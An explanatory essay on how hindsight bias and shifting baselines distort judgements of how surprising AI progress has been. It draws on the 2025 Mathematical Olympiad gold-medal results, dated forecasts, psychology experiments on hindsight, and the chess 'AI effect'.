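# Correcting for Hindsight When Judging How Surprising AI Progress Has Been

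## What it means to say that AI progress was surprising

Someone who calls AI progress surprising is comparing what an AI system did with what somebody expected beforehand. The outcome is usually easy to look up, but the expectation is harder to recover, because people who know the outcome misremember what they expected, and because each new system changes what they find impressive. Correcting for hindsight means comparing the outcome with expectations that people wrote down at the time.

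The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a good first case. It is a yearly contest in which the best school-age mathematicians from each country spend two days trying to solve six hard proof problems, each worth up to seven points. In July 2025, Luong and Lockhart announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025) that a Google DeepMind model had solved five of the six. The contest's coordinators graded the proofs and gave them 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. OpenAI reported the same score for one of its own models.

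Three years before OpenAI claimed a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a panel had thought it very unlikely that an AI would win gold by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters (people selected for an unusually accurate record on earlier questions) gave this a probability of 2.3%, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. Yet in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, an online discussion from the days of the announcement, one commenter wrote that the headline result "was obviously going to happen". Another replied that a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, had put it at about 40% just before. The first commenter then pointed to a bet they had made at about 20%. That bet is better evidence of foresight than most people can offer, but it shows only that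 the commenter thought the chance was better than one in five, which is far from thinking the result was obvious.

### Expectation, evidence and speed

People use the word "surprising" to describe what was expected of AI progress, what the evidence supported, or how fast progress was. What people expected is a historical fact that can be settled using documents. Deciding what their evidence supported requires judging how a careful person should have read the information available. The speed of progress is a measurement that doesn't depend on what anyone expected.

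Expectations differ between people and change over time. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reproduces a series of median predictions for when an AI would win an IMO gold medal. In July 2021 the median was 2043. A year later it was 2029, then 2028, and by July 2024 it was 2026. The medal therefore came eighteen years earlier than the 2021 median and one year earlier than the 2024 median. Someone who calls it a shock and someone who calls it roughly on schedule may both be right, because they may be comparing it with forecasts from different years.

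A bet between two writers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, shows how expectations can differ from the available evidence. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded his own probability that an AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad by 2025 as under 8% and Yudkowsky's as over 16%. Christiano's snap judgement had been that 2025 was totally out of reach. He later explained, in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market that a trader had set up for the bet, that he raised his number within a week after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. No AI system had improved during that week. His first number was too low given evidence that anyone could have looked up, and he attributed the mistake to overrating the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew well. His revised estimate of under 8% may have been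 a fair reading of the evidence in 2022, even though the event happened.

By the summer of 2025, forecasters had much more evidence. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, which Greg Burnham wrote just before the contest, gave AlphaProof, Google's specialised theorem-proving system, a 70% chance of gold if Google released a result. AlphaProof had come close the year before. The best large language models, the general text-producing systems behind chatbots, could solve only two problems out of six on a similar American contest. Burnham put 5% on a language model either finding a truly creative solution or solving problem 3 or problem 6, normally the hardest of each day. The two systems that won gold were language models, and both solved problem 3. The public evidence had therefore given good reason to expect an AI gold medal, but little reason to expect one from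 a language model.

As for the speed of progress, Google's systems scored 28 points in 2024, but they needed experts to translate the problems into formal languages and ran for two to three days. In 2025 Google's model scored 35, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported that in July 2026 a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote scored all 42. Even these scores measure progress only roughly, because the problems change every year. Burnham noted afterwards that more than 15% of the human contestants had solved problem 3 in 2025, a higher share than for any problem 3 in the previous ten years.

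Fast progress is not surprising if people expected it. Mowshowitz quotes a mathematician who found the 2025 result a personal blow but thought it had arrived "right on time" according to a published trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Progress can also be surprisingly slow. The median superforecaster on the 2022 panel expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

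### How to read a forecast

Suppose the best AI system scores 30 on a 100-question exam today, and a forecaster called Ana has to predict the best score in three years. An answer of "55" wouldn't show how sure she is, so she gives a probabilistic forecast, which assigns probabilities across all the possible scores. Her median is 55, meaning that she thinks a higher score is as likely as a lower one. Her 25th percentile is 48 and her 75th is 65, so she sees a 25% chance of a score below 48, a 25% chance of one above 65, and a 50% chance of one in between. Her 90th percentile is 75, meaning that she sees a 10% chance of a score above 75.

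Three years later a company announces a score of 80. Before anyone can judge Ana's forecast, someone has to resolve the question, which means deciding what value counts under rules written beforehand. Suppose the company's system searched the web, and the best score without searching is 62. If the rules forbid searching, the answer is 62 and Ana did well. If they allow it, the answer is 80, which falls in a range she gave less than a 10% chance.

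That is a surprise, but it does not prove that she forecast badly, since things with a one-in-ten chance do happen. To find out, one has to look at her calibration: the match between the probabilities she states and how often the events occur. This takes many forecasts. Over forty such questions, about four answers should land above her 90th percentile. If fifteen do, her forecasts run low. (If all forty are about AI, a single misjudgement about the field may lie behind the whole fifteen, so they are weaker evidence than fifteen unrelated misses.)

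Wording matters just as much in real questions. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) had a community median of 2026 before the July 2025 result, with the middle half of the probability between 2025 and 2028. The question stayed open after that result because neither winning system was open-source, and the Metaculus estimate later stood at August 2026. The market on Christiano's bet had no open-source condition and resolved to yes with Christiano's agreement. Yudkowsky had noticed the difficulty in 2021, when he called an open-source requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and gave his probability for the technical capability instead.

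### Hindsight bias and shifting baselines

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event more predictable after learning that it happened. Psychologists have measured it in experiments since the 1970s. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Hindsight bias*, explains that it undermines the test of a model of the world, which is how much probability the model assigned to what happened. People looking back overestimate the probability their own model assigned, so every model seems to pass.

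*BAIT* (2026), a test of whether language models can find biased passages in news, counts a text as showing hindsight bias only when it presents the outcome as having been obvious. By this standard, an article can report how analysts disagreed at the time and then add that the critics turned out to be right without showing hindsight bias.

A shifting baseline is a standard of comparison that moves with recent experience, so the same change looks smaller later, even to people who remember the past accurately. Within days of the 2025 result, Elon Musk called it "already borderline trivial for AI". Mowshowitz answered that Grok 4, the model from Musk's company, had scored 11.9%. Mowshowitz also describes a habit behind such remarks, in which people keep a list of things that AI cannot do. When a system does one of them, they decide that the task was listed by mistake and leave the rest of the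 list unchanged.

Some discounting is fair, provided the objection was already part of the standard. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* objects that the models often produce many solutions and submit the best, which no student may do. This is a reasonable point about comparing models with students. But the conditions Christiano set for the bet before the contest expressly allowed a system to generate many candidates and pick its favourite. Anyone who uses the objection to argue that AI fell short of what the bettors had in mind is applying a newer standard.

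In the Olympiad case, both distortions make the result seem less remarkable. Hindsight bias makes the gold medal seem expected, and the perfect score of 2026 makes 35 points seem modest. The distortions can also have opposite effects. Suppose the best score on Ana's exam went from 30 to 52, then to 72, then to 80. Because of the shifting baseline, an observer used to gains of twenty points a year finds a gain of eight surprisingly small. Hindsight bias, meanwhile, inclines the same observer to think that 80 was about what one should have expected. The two errors partly cancel, but the observer is still wrong, because Ana's forecast shows that 80 was surprisingly high.

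### Two claims about the past in arguments about risk

Much of the public argument over AI risk relies on claims about what people used to expect. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that AI capabilities "have consistently surprised experts for over a decade", and that this amplifies every category of risk because institutions prepare too late. By contrast, Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes someone a less reliable commentator.

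Selected predictions can support either "experts always underestimate AI" or "AI is always overhyped", but neither claim is true of all predictions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts of scores on hard mathematics and programming tests were much too low, but Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by then. A writer who collects only executives' promises will therefore find hype, while one who collects only superforecasters' benchmark predictions will find underestimates.

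### The order of the work

People can choose a standard to fit a result they have already seen, or choose forecasts to support the conclusion they want. The steps below are ordered to make both harder.

1. Choose the question. Say whose expectations are at issue, at what date, and about which event. "Gold by any AI system" and "gold by a language model" are different questions with different answers.

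2. Fix the standard. Write down the threshold, conditions and deadline as people understood them when they made the forecast. Christiano's list for the bet included 4.5 hours for each day's problems, no partial credit, and no adjusting the system after seeing the problems.

3. Find the record. Look for forecasts whose wording, author and date somebody preserved. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's gold result, recalled in the same message a forecast from 2021: 30% on a much easier mathematics benchmark by July 2025, at a time when Wei thought everyone else too optimistic. Such a recollection is useful mainly as a lead to the document.

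4. Calculate the surprise. Work out what probability the forecasters gave to an outcome at least as extreme as the one that occurred.

5. Check the selection. The Olympiad is famous partly because the forecasts missed, so find out what else the same people predicted at the same time. The 2022 panel answered 172 questions, of which 38 had known outcomes when the Forecasting Research Institute scored them, and on green technology the forecasters had expected too much.

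6. Draw inferences, and say how far they reach. Christiano did this in advance, writing in 2022 that an AI gold medal might move his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Accuracy about the near future may say little about who is right on the larger danger: on the 2022 panel, the correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk was close to zero.

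## How knowing the outcome distorts memory, and when it is fair evidence

After people learn the result, they tend to remember their forecast as closer to the truth than it was, which is the main reason to look up what they wrote at the time instead of asking them. But raising an estimate in hindsight is not always a mistake, because the outcome can itself be evidence of how predictable the event was.

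### Recalling one's own forecast

Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students at two Israeli universities to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. Either two weeks or three to six months later, the students, who had not known there would be a follow-up, had to recall their probabilities, or reconstruct any they had forgotten. They then marked which events they believed had happened. Psychologists call this procedure the memory design.

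About three-quarters of the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after the longer gap. The effect was weaker for events they believed had not happened, with 57% remembering lower probabilities than they had given.

The distortion was largest for events that had seemed unlikely. According to the line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to their data, when students believed an event had happened, they remembered an original estimate of 20% as about 61%, and one of 80% as about 84%. Some points on that line rest on five or fewer judgements, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Because of this distortion, the students remembered few surprises. They believed that a tenth of the events they had rated at 0% had occurred, but that hardly any of those they remembered rating below 30%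 had. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, which retells the experiment for intelligence analysts, remarks that analysts rarely appear, or allow themselves to appear, very surprised by the events they follow.

The psychologists also asked students who had made no predictions before the trips what they would have predicted. These students erred in the same direction about as often as those who had made predictions, so making a forecast and then losing track of it did not visibly reduce the error.

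### Judging as if the outcome were unknown

The other standard method doesn't use an earlier forecast. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, Fischhoff (2003) gave students a 150-word passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence stating how the war ended. Each of these groups was given a different ending, so three of the four endings were false. Everyone then estimated the probability of each of the four endings.

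Students who read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21.3% and 38.4%. The four groups that read an ending had otherwise read the same passage, yet the probabilities they gave their own endings added up to 171%. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with different events and students. In all 24 comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely when they had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

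Knowing the outcome also affected which facts the students thought had mattered. According to one sentence in the passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Hebrew-speaking students who read no ending rated its relevance 4.28 on a seven-point scale, while those who read of a British victory rated it 5.78. Someone reviewing old evidence about AI faces the same difficulty, because the benchmark result that fit what later happened now stands out from a dozen others that did not.

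In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of people who did not know it. In a third, he asked students who knew an outcome to guess the answers of other students who did not, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Psychologists call both of these experiments hypothetical designs. The third comes closest to what a commentator does when deciding what AI researchers should have seen coming.

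Two meta-analyses found hindsight effects of similar size. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and called the effect small, with a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the size of the estimate. For equal groups, that correlation is equivalent to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found a difference of 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of those who don't. The 2004 paper also found larger effects for almanac questions, such as distances between cities, than for real events and case histories.

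Replications of Fischhoff's original experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The two failed replications, from 2024 and 2025, also examined the role of depressive symptoms. They do not outweigh the pooled results of 95 studies, but they are a reason not to subtract a fixed 10.8 points from everyone's recollection.

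None of these experiments asked people about AI, so we can only extrapolate the size of the bias in that field. Forecasts about AI concern real events, which tends to make the effect smaller. But they also reach back years instead of weeks, so people have longer to forget what they said, and they have a lot to keep track of. Kaida and Kaida (2023), in *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias*, had 63 people answer either 20 or 50 factual questions, learn the correct answers and then recall their own. The group with 50 answers to learn had more distorted memories of the 20 questions that both groups had answered. They describe the study as a pilot, but someone who has followed every model release since 2020 is closer to the group with 50.

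### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

*Hindsight bias*, a 2012 review by the psychologists Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs, divides the bias into three components. Memory distortion means misremembering one's earlier judgement ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is the belief that the outcome had to happen. Foreseeability is the belief that one could have predicted it.

A person can show one form of hindsight bias without the others. In *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19*, Giroux, Derksen and colleagues (2022) asked Canadians and Americans in the summer of 2020 to estimate COVID-19 cases and deaths in six countries two months ahead. Eight to ten weeks later, they showed the same people the real numbers and asked them to recall their estimates. Among the 175 people in the analysis, the recalled estimates had moved towards the real numbers by 0.60 standard deviations. But on average the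 participants still rated the pandemic as unforeseeable, with a mean rating of −1.21 at first and −1.04 later on a scale from −3.5 to +3.5. In a second experiment, people imagined how someone like them would have answered two months earlier, and their foreseeability ratings did not differ from the original ones. Inevitability ratings rose among the Americans in that experiment but not among the Canadians.

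The study has weaknesses. A programming error removed the control questions, whose answers participants would not have learned, and every foreseeability rating came after the pandemic had begun. Still, how far people's memories had shifted was almost unrelated to how far their inevitability ratings had (a correlation of 0.05). Giroux and colleagues adapted their questions from a 2008 election study by Blank and others, which they report also found the components largely uncorrelated and sometimes moving in opposite directions.

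The three components of hindsight bias also differ in whether they vary with age. Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, had people predict how everyday situations would turn out. The older adults' recollections of their predictions shifted further towards the outcome than the younger adults' did, but the two groups did not differ in how foreseeable or inevitable the outcomes seemed to them.

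Motives may partly explain the separation. Groß and Bayen describe an experiment in which people who lost money on a risky, fictitious share purchase rated the loss as less foreseeable afterwards than before, which spared them some self-blame. Bystanders have less self-blame to avoid, and after Benjamin Netanyahu lost the 1999 Israeli election, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who feel in control of a bad outcome say they could not have seen it coming, while those who only watched it happen take credit for having known.

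An AI laboratory executive facing questions about an accident has a motive to call it unforeseeable, and a commentator who had no part in it has a motive to call it foreseeable. Neither statement is evidence of how likely the speaker thought the accident was before it happened. Someone can sincerely say "nobody saw this coming" and still misremember their own forecast as more accurate than it was.

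### What surprise does

A shocking result sometimes protects people from hindsight bias, because they can remember being shocked. The Nixon trips were known at the time more for what didn't happen than for what did. In the groups that predicted in February and answered again in June, about 60% of students remembered giving *higher* probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had not occurred. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that these students remembered being surprised by the lack of results and reconstructed their forecasts to match.

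But surprise also makes people look for an explanation, and if they find a good one, the bias can end up stronger than for an ordinary event. Roese and Vohs call this search sensemaking. New information strengthens memories that fit it, people arrange the facts into a story, and the better the story, the more inevitable the ending seems. People looking ahead can accept that many causes might lead to many results, but people looking back start from the one result that occurred and trace a path to it. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where one could have got lost going forwards.

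AI developers often announce a score and describe the training method in the same post, and within a week essays appear explaining why the method was always going to work. With these explanations in hand, a reader who found the score astonishing may find it obvious a few days later. A result that nobody can explain should stay surprising for longer, and people should remember more accurately that they doubted it.

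Some of this distortion is a by-product of learning. The abstract of *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 experiment in which people learned the true values of some objects, and their memories of their earlier estimates for other objects of the same type shifted as well. They also got better at estimating new objects, but they could no longer tell how much of their knowledge they had just gained.

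### Which remedies work

Telling people to ignore the outcome barely helps. In Fischhoff's second experiment, it reduced the shift only from 10.8 points to 9.2. Explaining the bias to people doesn't help either. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective on the field he started, concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct their past perspective might help.

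One way to reconstruct an earlier expectation is to think about how things could have gone differently. In a study that Roese and Vohs describe, physicians read a patient's symptoms and several competing diagnoses, then learned which diagnosis was right. Those who had to explain why each diagnosis might have been right showed less hindsight bias, though they still showed some. Roese and Vohs recommend thinking of two or three alternatives, because people who have to think of ten find it hard and take the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome was plausible.

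They call this strategy consistently effective. The evidence for remedies in general is less favorable. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. Their average combines attempts of every kind, so it may hide one that works, but it is a reason to expect only modest gains.

At the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, both AI systems that won gold scored exactly the minimum for it, so losing one more point would have meant a silver medal. Anyone who thinks that gold by 2025 was bound to happen can start by considering that alternative.

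*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers gave 90 people short scenarios with two possible outcomes. People who saw the actual outcome on the page, with instructions to disregard it, rated it 59% likely on average. When the same people were asked again with the outcome removed, their estimate fell to 49%, almost exactly the figure from people who had never seen it. On this account, some of the bias arises because people think an experimenter who displays the answer wants them to use it. But the researchers had explained hindsight bias to everyone at the start, so some participants may have known which way their second answer was supposed to move. Two weeks later, people's answers resembled the last ones they had given, whether or not those were biased. Someone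 who repeatedly tells friends that a result was obvious may therefore come to remember having expected it.

Does expertise help? Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among experts, but Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more tightly, found no relation.

The dependable remedy for distorted memory is a written record, because it makes remembering unnecessary. Recording the reasons for a forecast helps further. Kaida and Kaida cite earlier work in which people who remembered the reasons for their first answer showed less bias. A record can prove that a forecaster said 10% in 2022, but the forecaster may still believe that the event was inevitable or that 10% was a foolish estimate.

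### When a hindsight shift is rational

Whether a statement was foolish depends on what the evidence supported at the time, and knowing the outcome can legitimately change our answer. In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Hedden argues that people who learn that something happened should often become more confident that the earlier evidence pointed to it. He gives two reasons.

One reason the outcome can be fair evidence is that it carries information about what people knew beforehand. A juror in a case about a train derailment hears a short summary of what the railway knew, but long-serving employees knew more than any summary can convey. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so the derailment makes it more likely that the employees had seen signs of danger. Similarly, an outsider who learns that OpenAI's model won gold should suspect that its staff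 had seen strong internal results beforehand. The outcome adds little when judging forecasters who worked from public information, since anyone can look up most of what they had.

The other reason applies even to someone who has all the evidence, because it is often unclear how strongly a body of evidence supports a conclusion. Hedden imagines an analyst who is running a statistical analysis of a chemical and a rare cancer but cannot remember one step of the formula. One version of the step puts an exposed person's chance of cancer at 99.9%, and the other puts it at 0.1%. If an exposed person then gets the cancer, the analyst has good reason to think that the first version was right.

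A less extreme case shows how much of a shift is justified. In the earlier example, Ana was forecasting the best AI score on a 100-question exam. Suppose Ben reviews her evidence three years later and asks how strongly it supported a score above 60. The evidence supported a 60% chance if the recent gains reflected a steady trend, but only 20% if they came from a one-off trick. He finds the two readings equally plausible, so he averages the probabilities and estimates 40%.

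Now Ben learns that the score did pass 60. In 200 situations like this one, the 60% reading would be correct in 100 and the 20% reading in the other 100. The score would pass 60 in 60 of the first hundred and 20 of the second, or 80 in total. Three-quarters of those 80 come from the first hundred, so Ben should give the 60% reading a credence (a degree of belief) of 75% and the 20% reading 25%. His new estimate is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, which is ten points higher than before, and he has made no mistake in raising it.

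In general, if *m* is the average of the possible levels of support, weighted by how plausible they are, and *v* is their variance, then learning that the event happened moves the estimate from *m* to *m* + *v*/*m*. For Ben, *m* is 0.4 and *v* is 0.04, so the estimate rises by 0.1. The formula assumes that Ben should give an event a 60% chance if the evidence supports it at 60%.

Someone who is certain how strongly the evidence supported the event has no variance, so they should not change their estimate. Someone torn between 35% and 45% should move only from 40% to 40.6%. Nobody's estimate should end up above the highest one they took seriously, so Ben can never conclude that the event was obvious. If the score had stayed at or below 60, he should have lowered his estimate to 33.3%.

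The panel forecasts of an Olympiad gold medal make a good test. Superforecasters had put it at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. Suppose a reader today finds it equally plausible that the evidence of 2022 supported either number, which gives an average of about 5.5%. Learning that an AI won gold should raise this to 7.3%. The medal still comes out as very unlikely on the evidence of the time. But suppose the reader also holds a 5% credence that both groups had badly misread the evidence and that it really supported 40%, and divides the rest equally between the two panel figures. Then the estimate starts at 7.2% and rises to 16.4%. Most of the justified shift comes from the possibility that the forecasters made a large error, so anyone who claims a big shift ought to say what the error was. (Christiano did this for his own first guess, when he looked up the old problems and found that they were easier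 than he had assumed.)

Hedden supports the argument with a symmetry in probability. Most philosophers who write on the subject accept that people should become more confident of a claim when they learn that their evidence strongly supports it. If A makes B more probable, then B also makes A more probable. So learning that the claim is true should make people more confident that their evidence supported it.

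One objection is that a perfect reasoner would already know what the evidence supports, and so would have nothing to learn from the outcome. Hedden replies that even a perfect reasoner can have grounds for self-doubt. He borrows a case in which someone completes a correct proof and then hears that their coffee contained a drug that causes unnoticed logical errors in 99% of people. It would be unreasonable for them to stay certain of the proof. And even if perfect reasoners never change their judgments in hindsight, it would not follow that ordinary people shouldn't, because they really are uncertain about what complicated evidence shows.

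### Does the argument excuse the people in the experiments?

Some of the students in Fischhoff's first experiment were probably uncertain enough to justify the shift in their estimates. Those who read about the Gurkhas had a short text about an unfamiliar war and good reason to be unsure what it implied. With four possible endings, the average starting probability was 25%. By the formula above, a rise of 10.8 points from there would be justified for a student who found it equally plausible that the passage supported about 9% or about 41%. That is a lot of uncertainty but not an absurd amount, so the average shift does not by itself show that anyone reasoned badly.

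The psychologists knew that an outcome can be fair evidence of how likely it was. Fischhoff pointed out that a judge who had seen two British and two Gurkha victories in identical wars would be right to revise the odds after a fifth war. Fischhoff and Beyth gave the example of an urn of red and blue balls. If four draws give two balls of each colour, the estimated chance of drawing blue is 50%, and it should rise if the fifth ball is blue. Because such revisions are reasonable, they went on to ask people what they or others had said, or would have said, without knowing the outcome. An experimenter can check the answers to those questions.

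The defence can be extended to even these. People are often unsure what they thought in the past. If Ben never wrote anything down, he may have only a vague idea of how likely a high score seemed to him three years ago. If he also trusts that his past judgement was better than random, then learning that the event happened is some evidence that he had expected it. Let *X* be the probability he used to hold. If Ben is a Bayesian, learning the outcome raises his estimate of *X* by the covariance between *X* and the event, divided by the event's probability. This increase is positive whenever he believes that his past opinions tended to track the truth.

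But experiments can test whether a shift of this kind is rational. If people estimated their earlier forecasts as well as the information allowed, their estimates would sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, and the errors would roughly cancel over many events that happened. In the Nixon study, three-quarters of the students instead remembered their forecasts as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened. The fifteen outcomes of one trip are not independent, so this is weaker evidence than it looks, but the same one-sided error appears in many other studies.

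In Fischhoff's third experiment, most of the endings he gave students were false, so a student who trusted one could go wrong without reasoning badly. But one of the four endings of each story was true, and for the four true endings, students overestimated what uninformed students had said by 8.8 points on average, about as much as for the false ones. Hedden allows for results like this, granting that people may shift their estimates further than the evidence warrants, or for irrelevant reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. His argument shows that some shift is right, but the experiments suggest that people usually shift too far.

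Hedden also warns that attempts to remove the bias may make judgments worse if they remove the justified part as well. This warning applies to a jury deciding what a railway should have concluded from its evidence, but not to someone who wants to know what a forecaster wrote in 2022 and can read the forecast.

### What the outcome may change

The outcome of a forecast can be fair evidence of what the earlier evidence supported, but it shouldn't change one's view of what somebody believed if that person left a dated record. Christiano wrote in 2022 that an AI gold medal by 2025 had a probability under 8%. That record settles what he expected, regardless of the result or what he remembers now. Whether the evidence available in 2022 justified a higher probability is still open, and the gold medal is weak evidence that it did. Readers still have to interpret the record by the standards of its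 date. The distinction between what people believed and what the evidence supported also matters in disputes over what early writers on alignment expected.

When no record of a prediction exists, the direction of hindsight bias helps in judging how far to trust someone's memory of it. The bias would lead people to remember having predicted a success even if they hadn't. Alexander Wei remembers expecting far less progress than there was, with a score of only 30% by July 2025 on a benchmark much easier than the Olympiad. His recollection deserves more trust because it runs against the bias, though people who have something to excuse may also exaggerate how little they knew.

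Misremembering a forecast can lead people to prepare badly for later events. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of a decision-maker caught unprepared by an event that she had given a 30% chance but remembers having given 50%. She concludes that her forecast was fine and that she simply failed to act on it, so she resolves to be ready in future for anything she rates at 50%. She will then be unprepared again the next time an event she rates at 30% happens.

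## Fixing the standard of comparison as it stood at the time

A dated forecast records what somebody expected, but as baselines shift, readers may still measure the result against today's systems and tests. Comparing the result with the standard in use on the forecast date corrects this. It takes some work, because researchers keep replacing their standards, sometimes for good reasons.

### From fish to weather

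In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks that existed when they started their careers as normal and measures losses from there. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk further, and the new scientists treat those smaller stocks as normal. Pauly wanted his colleagues to take old accounts of catches seriously as data.

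A baseline can also move within a few years, which matters for AI because generations turn over too slowly to explain why a result from 2024 seems ordinary in 2026. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) measured how soon Americans stop remarking on unusual weather. The researchers searched 2.18 billion Twitter posts from March 2014 to November 2016, counted those containing weather words in each county and week, and compared the counts with local temperatures going back to 1981. Because some places and seasons had warmed or cooled more than others, they could check whether people who had already lived through several unusual years still commented on the same temperature.

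In the coldest quarter of the data, people posted more about the weather when a week was 3 °C colder than the same week in the 1980s. After more than five such years in a row, they no longer posted more than usual. People based their idea of normal on the weather two to eight years earlier, with the most weight on years two to four. Hot, humid weather seemed to lose its novelty even faster, though that estimate is less precise.

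But people had not adapted to the cold. Even after five to ten years of exposure, their posts about other subjects were still gloomier in unusually cold weeks. People can stop remarking on something that still affects them just as much, so a lack of comment on an AI ability is poor evidence that the ability no longer matters.

The baseline that Moore and colleagues derived is a weighted average of past temperatures. For year *y* it is *w*₂*T*(*y*−2) + … + *w*₈*T*(*y*−8), with weights that add up to 1. If the temperature rises steadily by *g* degrees a year and the average lag is *L* years, the current temperature exceeds the baseline by *g* × *L*. With a rise of 0.05 °C a year and a lag of four years, the gap is 0.2 °C today and will still be 0.2 °C in sixty years, when the weather is three degrees warmer. A person with this baseline therefore notices the rate of warming but not the total.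 When the researchers applied their estimated baseline to high-emissions climate projections, 26% of years in this century came out cooler than people would expect.

The five-year figure is for weather, and the figure for AI could be shorter or longer. People encounter new AI systems more often than freak winters, so they may get used to them sooner. But Moore and colleagues suspect that storms and floods are harder to get used to than average temperatures. An AI system winning an Olympiad gold medal is more like a storm than a change in average temperature, so people may take longer to get used to it.

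### The AI effect

The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. Chess is a well-documented case because the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter put his criterion in print. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered no. He thought programs might come to beat anyone at chess, but "they will not be exclusively chess programs". They would have general intelligence, and might say they were bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and recalls finding the prediction far-fetched even in 1979, but acknowledges that hindsight may have shaped this memory.

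In February 1996, IBM's computer Deep Blue won a game against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, before losing the match. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," Hofstadter said in a New York Times article, which The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. His book had listed chess as a creative pursuit alongside composing music and writing literature, but he now took chess off the list and kept the other two.

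He had a good reason to stop treating chess as proof of thought. In 1979 he had claimed that a machine could not reach the top at chess without general intelligence, but Deep Blue was now close to the top without any. Davis pointed out that it could not answer the question "What is checkmate?"

But the revision changes only what success at chess tells us about a machine, not how surprising the success was. Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that a program that could only play chess would never beat the champion, and in May 1997 Deep Blue won a full match against the champion. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, treated the two questions separately. He admitted that a year earlier he had told his students it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans, and he also noted how many people were now "rushing to assure us" that the machine was not intelligent.

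In 1957 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which was about thirty years too early. In 1996 he said he had not foreseen how much brute-force calculation would contribute, but he kept his standard and still called what Deep Blue did thinking.

There is less evidence that ordinary people behave like Hofstadter than one might expect from the name "AI effect". According to Stanford's business school, where Benoît Monin teaches, he and fellow psychologist Erik Santoro had about 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or trees, then rate how essential each of 20 traits is to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that people think machines lack, such as personality and morality. But they did not rate logic, language and other traits shared with AI as any less essential,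 Santoro and Monin note in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. The experiments also took place before ChatGPT made most people familiar with such systems.

### Telling a good objection from habituation

Sometimes people learn that a criterion was poor only when something passes it, so revising a standard does not prove that the reviser has merely got used to the result. It helps to check whether anyone had recorded the objection to the criterion beforehand.

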